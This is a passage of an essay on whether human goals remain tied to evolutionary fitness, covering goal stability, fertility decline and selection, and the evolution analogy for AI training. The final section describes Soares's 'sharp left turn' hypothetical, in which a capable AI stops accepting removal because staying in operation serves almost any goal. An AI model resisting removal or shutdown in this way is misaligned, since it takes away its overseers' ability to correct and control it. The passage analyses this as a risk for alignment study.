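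The argument seems right about Alice, but most changes in human goals are different. Alice knows what the werewolf will want, and each of them undoes the other's work. The boy who loves spaceships cannot foresee that he will love theoretical physics, and he could prevent the change only by refusing to learn, which would also make him a worse engineer. Nor does he undo his earlier work when he becomes a physicist.

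People also protect some goals and let others go. A commenter on *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* is ready to vow that if making the world better ever stopped feeling worthwhile, they would have their brain altered to restore the feeling. The same commenter would not mind losing their enjoyment of chocolate. They suggest that people protect goals about the outside world more than goals about themselves, or perhaps protect the goals that others praise.

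The distinction between outward and inward goals makes sense of Gandhi's refusal. Someone who wants less poverty in 2050 has a reason to worry about becoming a person who doesn't care about it, while someone who wants to enjoy her dinner in 2050 has no reason to worry about preferring a different dinner by then. But another participant points out that even outward goals should be able to change in response to evidence. A man who wants more people to have lasting relationships would not want to keep that goal if he learned that such relationships made people unhappy.

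So the argument from coherence supports only the prediction that capable planners will try to stabilise a goal if it concerns the future of the world and they can foresee and prevent its loss. Humans can do this only clumsily, by making vows, forming habits and choosing their company. An agent that could rewrite its own mind would find it much easier, so the argument matters more for some imagined AI systems than for people.

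### Dennett's robot and Stanovich's leash

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates how selection could build a planner that stops serving it. He imagines a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The man could house the capsule in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the installation could not move if someone decided to build a motorway there. He therefore builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

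The owner will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots that would compete with it for fuel, so it also has to judge when an alliance is worthwhile. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve and turn out badly for the owner. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause.

In Dennett's comparison, the fixed installation is like a plant, the robot is like an animal and the sleeping owner stands for the genes, which cannot respond to events as they happen. He uses the story mainly to discuss whether human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, but it also gives some support to both sides on whether goals are fixed. The robot starts with an ultimate goal, to protect its owner, and its secondary goals are supposed to serve it. But if another robot can talk it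 out of protecting him, the ultimate goal was not fixed. Selection was also in a weaker position than the owner, who could write "keep me alive until 2401" into his robot. Selection gave humans drives but no instruction about genes.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a similar contrast in *The Robot's Rebellion*, between a brain on a short leash and a brain on a long one. The short-leash brain consists of fast, automatic systems that respond to particular triggers. According to *Metapsychology*'s review of the book, these systems usually serve a person's interests by serving her genes' interests, but favour the genes when the two diverge. As our ancestors' problems became too complicated for hard-wired responses, humans also evolved the long-leash brain, a general-purpose "analytic system". It can notice when an automatic response is prompting a person to do something she does not want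 on reflection.

The analytic system does not always control behaviour. Another review, Prospect's *what drives the human*, gives the example of people buying a chocolate bar despite their best intentions. It also mentions contraception, which lets people seek pleasure from sex while blocking its genetic function, reproduction.

Stanovich's contrast explains how a person can resist one automatic response, but not where the analytic system gets its standards. A general planner needs a goal before it can reject anything. A woman who leaves the chocolate on the shelf may be thinking of her health, or of how she will look at her sister's wedding. Fear of illness and the wish for admiration could also come from drives. Resisting one drive therefore does not show that she can resist all of them at once, and a defender of the fixed-objective reading can accept nearly everything Stanovich says.

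Stanovich also criticises evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, over human rationality. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) agree that methods from mathematics, economics and philosophy are useful for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge and understanding markets. But they see no justification for measuring human rationality by those goals, which they consider the wrong ones from an evolutionary perspective. They may be right about what human reasoning evolved to do, but an investor who wants to understand the bond market still has that goal and can reason well or badly about it.

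### Four test cases

The two readings are easier to compare on choices that seem to go against a drive.

Byrnes's example of refusing a drug for fear of addiction seems to be a problem for the fixed-objective reading, because the drug would be intensely rewarding. He also imagines an all-powerful alien who wants people to take the drug, and who has built their brains so that the drug becomes a goal as soon as they try it. People can defeat the alien by working this out and never trying the drug. On the fixed-objective reading, they must refuse because they expect the drug to reduce their satisfaction overall, through illness, debt and lost friends. This is plausible for heroin, but it implies that they would accept a drug that was free, harmless and pleasant for life, and many people would probably still hesitate. On the variable-goal reading, they refuse because the drug would create a new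 goal that competes with their present ones. But new hobbies also create new goals, and people don't avoid them for that reason. Perhaps this is because a hobby, unlike the drug, usually doesn't threaten to crowd out everything else.

The second case is a prisoner who refuses food for weeks to win a political demand. If people served only their bodily needs, he would eat. A broader fixed objective can include loyalty and the approval of his comrades, so that the shame of giving up outweighs his hunger. This might work if he expects to survive. If he expects to die, he can't be acting for future satisfaction, so the explanation has to be that dying for the cause feels better to him now than giving in. On the variable-goal reading, he wants the demand met, and eating would defeat his purpose. Someone who holds this view must still explain why hunger strikes are rare, presumably by saying that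 learned goals compete with hunger and usually lose.

Another choice could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the prison governor offers to grant the demand in full if the prisoner lets everyone believe that he lost his nerve. He should refuse if the strike serves his need for approval, and accept if he wants the demand met.

Lifelong celibacy is less informative because the fixed-objective and variable-goal readings explain it in similar ways. Suppose a woman enters a convent at 22 and keeps her vow until she dies at 80. On the fixed-objective reading, either her sexual desire was weak, or company, respect and a sense of God's approval outweighed it for 58 years. The variable-goal reading easily explains why she took the vow, but it also has to explain why this goal lasted when so many others change. The reason could be the routine of the convent, the other nuns and the lack of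 temptation, which are much the same things that count as satisfactions on the fixed-objective reading. The two readings would be easier to distinguish if she lost her faith. She would have good reason to stay and keep quiet if she had been planning for company and respect all along, but if her goal had been to serve God, those comforts might no longer be enough to keep her there.

The last case is a couple who adopt an unrelated baby. Adoption usually does little to spread their genes, but the fixed-objective reading can accommodate it fairly easily, because a drive to care for babies could respond to a baby's face and cries without any check on whose baby it is. But the couple spent years on forms and interviews before there was any baby to respond to, so on this reading the expectation of loving a child must have been rewarding enough by itself. The variable-goal reading will probably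 need the same innate drive to explain why people so reliably come to love the children they raise. On this reading, though, the couple also have a goal, the child's flourishing, that is no longer a means to anything else.

The difference shows up when the father buys life insurance, which will pay out only after his death, when none of his drives can be satisfied. On the fixed-objective reading, he must be buying peace of mind, so he should be just as happy with a cheap pill that made him feel certain the child was provided for. Most parents would presumably refuse the pill and buy the insurance.

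### Could any choice refute the fixed-objective reading?

A defender of the fixed-objective reading can say that the father refuses the pill because the thought of leaving his child with nothing feels terrible now, even if he would feel fine after taking it. The same answer works for the harmless drug and for the prisoner who expects to die. It also works for every other possible choice, since one can always suppose that the chosen plan felt best to the person who chose it.

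The original theory was that people choose whatever they expect to satisfy their drives most over their lives. This answer implicitly replaces it with the theory that people choose whichever plan feels best to think about. The new theory may well be true, and it fits Byrnes's account of the steering system. But how a plan feels depends on what a person has learned, and it changes as she learns more. Even if she always follows the most attractive plan, she can want chicken soup one year and lentils the next. Her goals change while the way she chooses stays the same, which is consistent with the variable-goal reading.

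The fixed-objective reading is falsifiable if its defenders list the drives and their rough strengths in advance, then predict choices such as the father's. If he buys the insurance and rejects the pill, that counts against a theory of expected lifetime satisfaction. So far these tests are mostly thought experiments, which rely on guesses about what most parents would do rather than on data. But a theory that fits whatever the father does doesn't define the inner objective that selection supposedly produced clearly enough to compare it with fitness.

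The variable-goal reading can become empty too. If a person's goal can be anything, every action fits some goal, so the reading can't make predictions without an account of how people acquire goals and why they give them up.

### An agent that selects its own rewards

In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), Gershman tries to provide such an account by modelling an agent that repeatedly selects its own reward function. The agent picks a goal state, sets the reward to 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, and then learns how to get there.

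If the agent selected goals only by how much reward it could expect, it would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman's agent instead looks for goals at which it will do better than it currently predicts. Let *V* be the value it would actually get by pursuing a goal, counting later rewards for less, and let *V̂* be its current estimate of that value. When the agent adds up all the surprises it can expect along the way, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

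$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

Gershman calls *U* the expected prediction error. The table shows three possible goals, with invented numbers.

| Goal | Actual value | Current estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solve a new maze | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Solve an impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the new maze, although the door is worth more. Once it knows the way through, its estimate rises to 0.8, the expected prediction error falls to zero and it moves on to something else. It cannot easily cheat by treating everything as rewarding, because it would then expect rewards everywhere and make no prediction errors.

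Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to value itself. With weights of 0.2 on value and 0.8 on expected prediction error, the new maze scores 0.56 at first and 0.16 once the agent has learned it, while the door scores 0.18 throughout. The agent therefore solves the maze and then goes back to the door, unless it finds something new to learn.

Experiments on children's play fit the idea that people plan efficiently for goals they choose themselves. In one that Gershman cites, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most of those asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to play tended to jump for the high ones. In another, experimenters put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral on the floor. Children asked to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most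 of those asked to play followed the spiral. Jumping is an inefficient way to get a pencil, but it works well if the goal is to play a jumping game. Adults do similar things; one man, for example, set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

Gershman says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that researchers still have to test whether it predicts which goals people choose. One difficulty is that the agent has to judge how much too low its estimate is before it has learned the task. The model also seems better suited to puzzles and hobbies than to the nun's vow, since little about convent life can still surprise her after 58 years.

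The agent's goals change, but the rule for selecting them does not, so expected prediction error could be called its fixed objective. This objective is very different from the one that the fixed-objective reading attributes to people, because it is not specifically about food, sex or approval and does not specify any outcome that the agent is always trying to reach.

Gershman's model also helps explain why a fixed objective is easy to find after the fact. He notes that we can describe such an agent as an ordinary one with a single reward function if we count its internal state as part of its situation. For the woman who became a vegetarian, the function might give 1 for chicken soup while she eats meat and 1 for lentils once she has stopped. This function never changes and fits both years perfectly, but we can't use it to predict when she will give up meat or what she will want if she later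 takes up fishing. The existence of a fixed function therefore tells us nothing about her. The fixed-objective reading needs a function that is reasonably short, refers to her drives and predicts what she will do next.

Gershman prefers to keep the two levels separate, partly because an agent that has settled on a goal can plan without considering all the others. He also thinks the separation better captures decisions such as having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A parent could not have used the rewards of parenthood to plan her life before she had any idea what they were, though she may later call the change a discovery about herself.

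### Do people plan or copy plans?

All of this assumes that people really plan, but another objection is that they mostly copy plans from others. Byrnes's example is ordering a cake well in advance because one wants to eat it. A critic replies that people do this only if they have picked up the habit of ordering food ahead. The critic loves cake too, but had never thought of ordering one a week early.

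On this view, much long-term planning is acting out familiar stories. A pupil near the end of school starts looking at universities, without having compared every possible life, because everyone around her does or because it suits the kind of person she wants to be. Her behaviour looks purposeful because people copied those who succeeded, which spread the habits that led to success over many generations. This would also explain why people are often so bad at pursuing their stated goals in unusual ways.

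The critic also asks how a brain could learn that ordering a cake leads to eating it, when the reward arrives a week later. This would be difficult for an animal that learned only by trial and error. But a planner with a model of the world can believe the baker who tells her the cake will be ready on Saturday, and use this information the first time she hears it, without waiting for a reward.

The critic also claims that strong desires do not produce long-term plans without a social story to support them, and this part of the objection is easier to test. For example, the critic thinks most drug addicts do not make long-term plans to get drugs. The evidence Gershman cites suggests otherwise. Some people who want prescription drugs move from doctor to doctor until one agrees, or tamper with medical records. A 1985 study of heroin users found that daily users consumed about $36 of heroin a day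 and funded this through organised economic activity, often in the drug trade. Both groups may have learned many of these methods from other users, but they still had to adapt them to particular doctors, debts and customers.

Copying and planning are therefore hard to separate in practice. A school leaver can copy the idea of going to university and then work out how to pay for it herself. The critic accepts a mild version of this, in which people imagine a dream job, feel drawn to it and work backwards to the steps. People probably copy most of the outlines of their plans and many of their goals, then use planning to adapt them to circumstances that the people they copied never faced.

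If so, the fact that people copy goals does not show whether any human goal is fixed. The school leaver may go to university because she wants her friends' approval, in which case the copied goal serves a drive. She may also come to love chemistry there and keep studying it after her friends have lost interest.

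## Have human goals drifted away from reproduction?

A school leaver who copies her friends' plan to go to university will probably also pick up their ideas about when to have children and how many. If she has one child and her great-grandmother had seven, that difference alone does not show that human goals have drifted away from reproduction. Family size can change for several reasons, one of which does not require anyone's goals to change.

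### Four things called drift

Old drives can have new effects in a new environment, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. *Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris, 2019) gives the example of vitamin C. Most mammals make their own, but the ancestors of monkeys and apes lost the ability, presumably because they ate so much fruit that it made no difference. Millions of years later, sailors on long voyages without fruit or vegetables got scurvy. Their bodies worked as before, but their diet had changed. Drives can misfire in the same way, as the taste for sugar does now that sugar is cheap. Calling this drift is misleading, because people still want what they have always wanted.

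Goals can also change within a person's lifetime. A woman who wants no children at 22 may want two at 34, and a man who planned on four may decide after the first that one is enough. These changes need not add up over generations, because if people in every generation change their minds in much the same way, the average number of children people want stays the same from one generation to the next.

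Values can change through culture as well. Children learn what a normal family looks like from their parents, friends, teachers and television. Unlike a change in one person's values, a new norm can pass to the next generation. It can also spread through a whole country within a single generation, far faster than any gene.

Finally, the drives themselves can change genetically. If people who love babies have more children, genes that contribute to this love become more common. This is usually the slowest of the four changes, and it tends to bring people's desires closer to reproduction.

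### What contraception illustrates

Contraception is the standard example of people pursuing a drive while defeating its function, and it mainly illustrates old drives having new effects. Suppose a couple in 1750 and a couple today have the same desire for sex and the same reluctance to have a fifth child. The couple in 1750 has the child anyway, and the couple today avoids it only because they have the pill.

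People have to choose to use contraception, and their desire for sex does not explain how many children they want. A couple who stop at two because all their friends did are following a cultural norm, and a woman who stops taking the pill at 34 because she now wants a child has changed her goal. Reliable contraception makes such wishes matter much more, because it lets people have roughly the number of children they decide on, at least if they want few.

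It is also an exaggeration to say that selection gave people only a desire for sex, which automatically produced children until modern technology separated the two. Sotala disputes this story in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. These methods may not have worked well. But if people could limit births to some extent for thousands of years and still had large families, many of them probably wanted children, or at least did not mind having them.

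Not every use of contraception lowers fitness. A mother who waits two years between births may raise more surviving children than one who doesn't wait. Morris gives a clearer example of lost fitness, a childless woman of 30 who is an only child of only children and has had her fallopian tubes tied. Her inclusive fitness is close to zero and will probably stay there. Her health, friendships and career can still get better or worse for another fifty years. Most of her drives work as they did in her ancestors, but they no longer affect how many copies of her genes she leaves.

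### How many children people have

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the rate is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024 and, by UN projections, 8.3 billion in July 2026 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Most of the coming growth is due to earlier generations having had many children, who are now having children of their own. A population can therefore keep growing for decades after its fertility rate falls to 2.1.

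The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's fertility figures are too high. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they adjusted the UN's 2026 figure of 2.23 births per woman for recent birth registrations in countries such as Egypt and Mexico, and got 2.19 at most. They also estimate that the world needs about 2.20 births per woman to replace its population, rather than 2.1, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They accept that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within the margin of error. More importantly, they predict that the population will peak at around nine billion in about 2056, nearly thirty years earlier than the UN projects. Very low fertility is also no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and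 0.87 in Thailand.

These are counts of births, which can fall without any change in what parents want. Suppose every couple wants two children who live to adulthood. If a third of children die young, couples need three births on average, and if almost none die, they need only two. Falling child mortality could therefore explain a good part of the fall from the very high birth rates of the past. It can't explain the current birth rate in Thailand, where few children die and the average woman has fewer than one child.

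Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick looked at housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and found that none of these was enough to explain the decline in birth rates by itself. They speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness easier. If they are right, people might want children as much as ever and still have fewer, because they also want other things and large families now cost more. We can't tell from birth rates alone whether people want children less or whether children have become more expensive.

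### Do small families pay off later?

Small families may only look bad for fitness because one generation is too short a time to judge. Parents of two can give each child more attention, schooling and inheritance than parents of six. If those advantages led to more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, having two children could be the better strategy in the long run. This is plausible, since *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, which uses church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a mother had and how successfully those children reproduced.

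Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea using records covering four generations, from 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 to their descendants. They asked whether small families and high social position were associated with greater social and economic success in later generations, and with more children.

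The Royal Society paper *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) found that small families produced more prosperous descendants, an advantage still visible across four generations. The benefit was greatest for those who were already well off. But neither small families nor high socioeconomic position predicted greater reproductive success among the descendants, and people with few children had fewer descendants in the long run.

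A couple with four children, each of whom has two, will have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children can equal this only if each of them has four, so the hypothesis requires the children of small families to have far more children than their peers, not just slightly more. In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, Collins similarly argues that investment of any kind raises fitness only if it eventually leads to more children and not only to higher status. In Sweden it seems to have led only to higher status. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) describes the other side of the trade-off, which is that people with many siblings in modern low-fertility societies tend to do worse in school tests, leave education earlier and earn less.

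The study is observational, so families of different sizes may have differed in other, unrecorded ways. It also covers decades in which Sweden had no famine and fought in neither world war, whereas a small, rich family might do better than a large, poor one mainly in a disaster. As with the valley and hillside birds, selection can favour a precaution that reduces reproduction in good times if a whole lineage shares the same risks.

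But the disasters would have to be severe. Suppose that large families increase their numbers by 20% a generation while small families shrink by 10%. After four generations, the large families have gained on the small ones by a factor of about 3.2. To cancel this, a disaster would have to kill more than two-thirds of the people in the large-family lineages every four generations and spare everyone in the others. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviews attempts to model such scenarios and reports that conditions in which late-breeding, low-fertility lineages win have proved extremely difficult to find. She also finds no evidence that small families ever gain the supposed long-term advantage. So low modern fertility probably does reduce fitness, and it needs an explanation other than a hidden long-term benefit.

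### Copying small families

Colleran distinguishes three evolutionary approaches to the decline in fertility. The first treats it as a mismatch, in which people still strive for sex and status but these no longer lead to large families. In the second, researchers assume that people weigh the costs and benefits of children fairly well, and look for what has changed in the costs. In economies where earnings depend on education, for example, parents can spend almost without limit on each child's prospects. The third starts from the fact that people learn from one another.

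People who copy the successful can pick up useless or harmful habits along with the ones that led to success. For example, the most admired person in a village might be a teacher with a brick house and two children, who had only two because training and work took up her twenties. Her neighbours want what she has, so they send their daughters to school, save for brick houses and come to see two children as the right number. They admire her for her job rather than her small family, though having few children may have helped her get that job.

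On this account, an old tendency to copy successful people has a new effect because the positions people admire now often go to those who put off having children. People acquire a new value through this tendency, without any change in their genes. Cultural change and mismatch can therefore be two parts of the same explanation.

Another hypothesis in Colleran's review is that women have fewer children when they live among friends and colleagues instead of kin, because relatives have a genetic interest in new babies and encourage them more. A third possibility is that one cultural change makes another easier. Once mass education has spread, for example, it can carry new ideas about family size to people who would never have met anyone who held them.

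Culture can also raise fertility. dynomight expects that he would want children less if he had grown up where people thought babies were in bad taste, and much more if he had grown up where people saw them as the central purpose of life. He concludes that many people who still have children do so partly because their parents taught them to value families. If so, innate drives alone would produce a lower birth rate than the present one.

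Children of large families tend to have larger families themselves. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that this link persists in France but has weakened. Allowing for social and economic differences, it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of developed countries found that the link had stayed the same or grown stronger, so the French trend may not be general. The link also combines everything that parents pass on, including both genes and ideas about how large a family should be.

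### Selection on family size today

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences between its members. For family size it seems to be low but not zero. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf et al., 2015) studied about 6,800 British and Dutch women and estimated that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in how many children they had and 15% of the variation in their age at first birth. Genes associated with an earlier first birth also tended to be associated with having more children, though the margin of error was wide. If that is correct, selection is favouring earlier motherhood.

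Biologists use the breeder's equation to predict how fast selection will change a trait:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here *h*² is the heritability and *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, *S*, is the average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average among everybody.

Suppose that 200 women have 300 children between them. Of these women, 55 have no children, 45 have one, 60 have two, 25 have three and 15 have four. The mean is 1.5 children, and the variance is also 1.5. If someone asked all 300 children how many children their mother had, the average answer would be 2.5. Childless women do not appear in these answers at all, while each mother of four appears four times. *S* is therefore 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. More generally, if μ is the mean and σ² the variance of family size,

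$$S = \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\mu} - \mu = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = \frac{1.5}{1.5} = 1$$

With a heritability of 0.1, and assuming that the same figures hold for fathers, *R* is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The next generation would average 1.6 children each instead of 1.5. If selection continued at this pace, fertility would rise to the replacement level of 2.1 in six generations, or about 180 years.

These values are illustrative, and the prediction holds only if nothing else changes. World fertility fell by one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, a little more than one generation. That is ten times the change in the example, and in the opposite direction. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick calculate that the average country has been losing about 0.062 births per woman each year. At that rate, cultural and economic change would cancel the effect of a generation of selection in under 20 months.

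Education is a real example of the same imbalance. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) found that Americans born between 1931 and 1953 who had more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling tended to have fewer children. The paper estimated that this selection would reduce schooling by about a month and a half per generation. However, average schooling in the United States rose by several years over the twentieth century.

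Selection could still matter over many centuries if culture became stable. Colleran describes models in which culture never stabilises, because people invent and spread new ways of life faster than selection can respond to the old ones. A gene that makes people resist the appeal of a long career would do little to help them resist the next new way of life.

Contraception has probably also changed which drives selection acts on. When people had little control over births, a strong desire for sex would often have produced children whether or not they wanted them. Now a person who strongly desires sex but is indifferent to babies may leave no descendants. People who actively want children will leave more, so selection now acts more directly on the desire for children and perhaps less on the desire for sex. This shifts human drives towards reproduction, the opposite of the drift people usually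 have in mind.

### Seven ancestral goals

To judge how far people have moved from what selection favoured, dynomight scored seven human motives one at a time. He took the list from the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, who based it on the connection between human goals and reproduction. A score of 0 means modern people completely disregard the motive, and 10 means they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

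| Goal | Score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, warmth and other physical needs | 9.5 | People are very keen not to starve or freeze, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid violence and accidents but handle uncertain risks poorly |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends with moderate effort, but have substitutes such as television |
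| Status | 10 | Interest seems as strong as ever |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Interest remains high despite technological substitutes and other activities |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the comparison with ancestral groups is very uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Fertility is falling, but people freeze eggs, undergo difficult treatments and adopt at great cost |

The average is 8.2, but dynomight says he made the numbers up, and nobody has measured how strongly ancestral people pursued any of these goals. He thinks his conclusion, that people still pursue them fairly well, would hold with other people's guesses. That seems likely for food and safety, but much less certain for keeping a mate.

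Even if every score were accurate, the average would be a poor guide to reproduction. A person who scored 0 on parenting and 10 on everything else would average 8.6. That is higher than the average for dynomight's modern human, yet she would have no interest in children and, with reliable contraception, might well have none. Reproduction requires several things to go right together, so one failure can prevent it even if the rest go well. A fairer summary of the table might be that people remain very good at staying alive and are somewhat less good at reproducing.

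dynomight draws two conflicting conclusions himself. One is that the goals survived and their connection with reproduction did not. A person can pursue all seven goals admirably and never think of donating sperm or eggs, which would now spread genes far more effectively. The other is that things could have gone much worse. Birth control might have put an end to babies altogether, yet many people go to extraordinary lengths to have them, and some even select embryos for particular genes.

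A reader of dynomight's essay adds that people accept some substitutes and refuse others. Most would happily eat sweets with no calories, and society tolerates sex without a chance of children. But the idea of raising an artificial child, or of taking a pill that produces the feelings of parenthood, horrifies many people. Some birds, by contrast, will neglect their own eggs to sit on a much larger fake one. The reader suggests that humans evolved a general resistance to substitutes in the areas that matter most. A simpler explanation may be that parents want the child and not the feeling, as the father who bought life insurance seemed to. Either way, this refusal limits how far substitutes can divert the parenting drive, though it doesn't stop people from deciding not to have children.

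### Did selection succeed?

Cannell thinks humans are obviously an evolutionary success. He measures a species' success by something like the number of copies of its genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. That is plausible, since if a typical ape species had 300,000 members, 8.3 billion humans would be nearly 28,000 times as many. He regards the goals of individuals as irrelevant because evolution always works by trying many variants, most of which fail. On this view, someone who objects that people do not think about fitness is criticising a detail of the human design and ignoring how well it scores.

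But selection has no tendency to make a species numerous, so this score does not measure what it was selecting for. One of Cannell's critics adds that any search process will appear to succeed if an extreme result can be labelled the target after the fact. A species' numbers may also have little to do with its goals. Another participant proposes measuring success by a species' total body mass, and on that measure only cattle do better than humans. Cattle are numerous because people like beef and milk, not because cattle have goals well suited to spreading their genes. Human numbers owe a lot to human goals, since people grew food and fought disease because they wanted themselves and their children to live. Those numbers are good evidence that these drives still work, but weak evidence about the wish to have children.

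Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we should find traces of others that reached our level and died out, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. We find none, but we would expect the same if no other species had ever got that far. He acknowledges a related difficulty, that we could not be here to ask the question if our own ancestors had failed.

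His best evidence about motives comes from history. Noble families often talked of bloodlines and heirs, and "be fruitful and multiply" is very old advice. He argues, on his opponents' terms, that some people have consciously wanted something close to fitness. This is partly right, but many of those families left the estate to one son and sent other children to monasteries and convents, which fits a desire to preserve a name and a fortune better than a desire for as many descendants as possible.

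Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, reaches a similar verdict by a different standard. She accepts that people are not trying their hardest to have children, but argues that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks and ideas as well as animals. Humans may be doing astonishingly well by that standard, because she thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps spreading through the galaxy, although she also sees a large chance that it will destroy itself.

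One reply to Grace is that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a species would tend to pursue them almost regardless of what it wanted. Human success at surviving and expanding would then be weak evidence about whether people kept the particular goals that selection favoured. Another reply is that past selection does not settle how to extend its criterion to new cases. If our descendants replaced their DNA with some other material, they would score zero on spreading DNA but might score very well on spreading the new material. The two criteria have always agreed until now, so we cannot use the history of life to determine which was the real one.

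Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection failed to produce minds that want what it selected for. Yudkowsky holds that people's behaviour diverged from genetic fitness only when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for selection to respond, rather than soon after they took up farming. Soares, in a passage that Cannell quotes, stresses that people can now reason about genetic fitness and still don't eat or have sex for its sake.

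Soares accepts in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that it may be meaningless to ask whether evolution "wanted" many descendants or many copies of our genes. He doesn't think this makes matters any better, because people would carry on exactly as before even if someone settled the question tomorrow. This seems true, and dynomight's experience supports it. While writing about how grubby and accidental his own goals were, he noticed that understanding them had barely changed how much he wanted them.

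The two sides disagree less about human beings than their conclusions suggest. Our world looks like a success compared with one in which nobody cares about children, and like a failure compared with one in which men spend their life savings on the chance to donate sperm. Both comparisons are fair. If fertility recovered by 2300 because most people were by then descended from those who loved children, Cannell could count this as further proof of success. Soares could reply that these people love their children and still care nothing for their genes. Neither would have to concede anything, so this part of the dispute is about how to measure success, and demographic data can't resolve it.

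Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could find out how much of the fall in births comes from a weaker wish for children and how much from the cost of raising them, for example by asking several generations the same questions about desired family size and then tracking births when raising children becomes cheaper. Historians could establish how well premodern birth control worked. If it worked well, then people could separate sex from reproduction before modern technology, and the claim that only modern technology made this possible is wrong.

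Cannell's commenters also disagree about whether groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else. One expects that they will. Another replies that culture explains their large families better than genes do, and that no community is immune to outside influence. The answer depends on how many of their children stay in the community. If each couple raises six children, the community grows as long as more than two of the six stay and have equally large families. Those who leave carry their parents' genes but may have only two children.

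## Whether the comparison with machine training holds

Writers on AI care whether human evolution counts as a success mainly because some of them use it to predict what trained machines will want. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want and pursue other things.
3. Machine training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused this.
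4. Therefore, trained systems may come to pursue something other than their training objective.

The first premise is acceptable shorthand, and the second is true of what people want, even though most still have children. The third is the hardest to assess because it is about causes. Selection and gradient descent both adjust a system according to its results, but this similarity doesn't support the argument if people came to want other things because of some feature of selection that training lacks.

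The conclusion is only that trained systems may pursue something other than their training objective. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical post, attacks a stronger version, in which evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The single case of human evolution cannot support that stronger conclusion. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, a character called Simplicia says that experience flatly contradicts it, because people constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is a fair description of how the systems behave, but good behaviour in training doesn't show what a system is pursuing, since the agent that wants light and the agent that wants to press the button both behave as their training rewarded.

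### Soares on capabilities and alignment

The best-known form of the argument is Soares's claim, in *A central AI alignment problem*, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will eventually become competent far outside the situations it trained in, much as humans reached the moon without being selected over generations for building rockets. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will break down at the same time.

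Evolution is his central analogy. Humans became able to reason about fitness, but they invented condoms instead of starting to pursue it.

Soares explains the difference by comparing good thinking to a well that many paths lead into. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Nothing comparable pulls a system towards any particular goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at goals that happen to fit the training cases. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes her bridge can carry 20 tonnes will find out when it collapses under 15. But if one engineer builds sound bridges for the fee and another builds them to help travellers, both engineers' bridges stand, so the results correct neither motive.

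Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI later becomes much more capable, its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept removal fails because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

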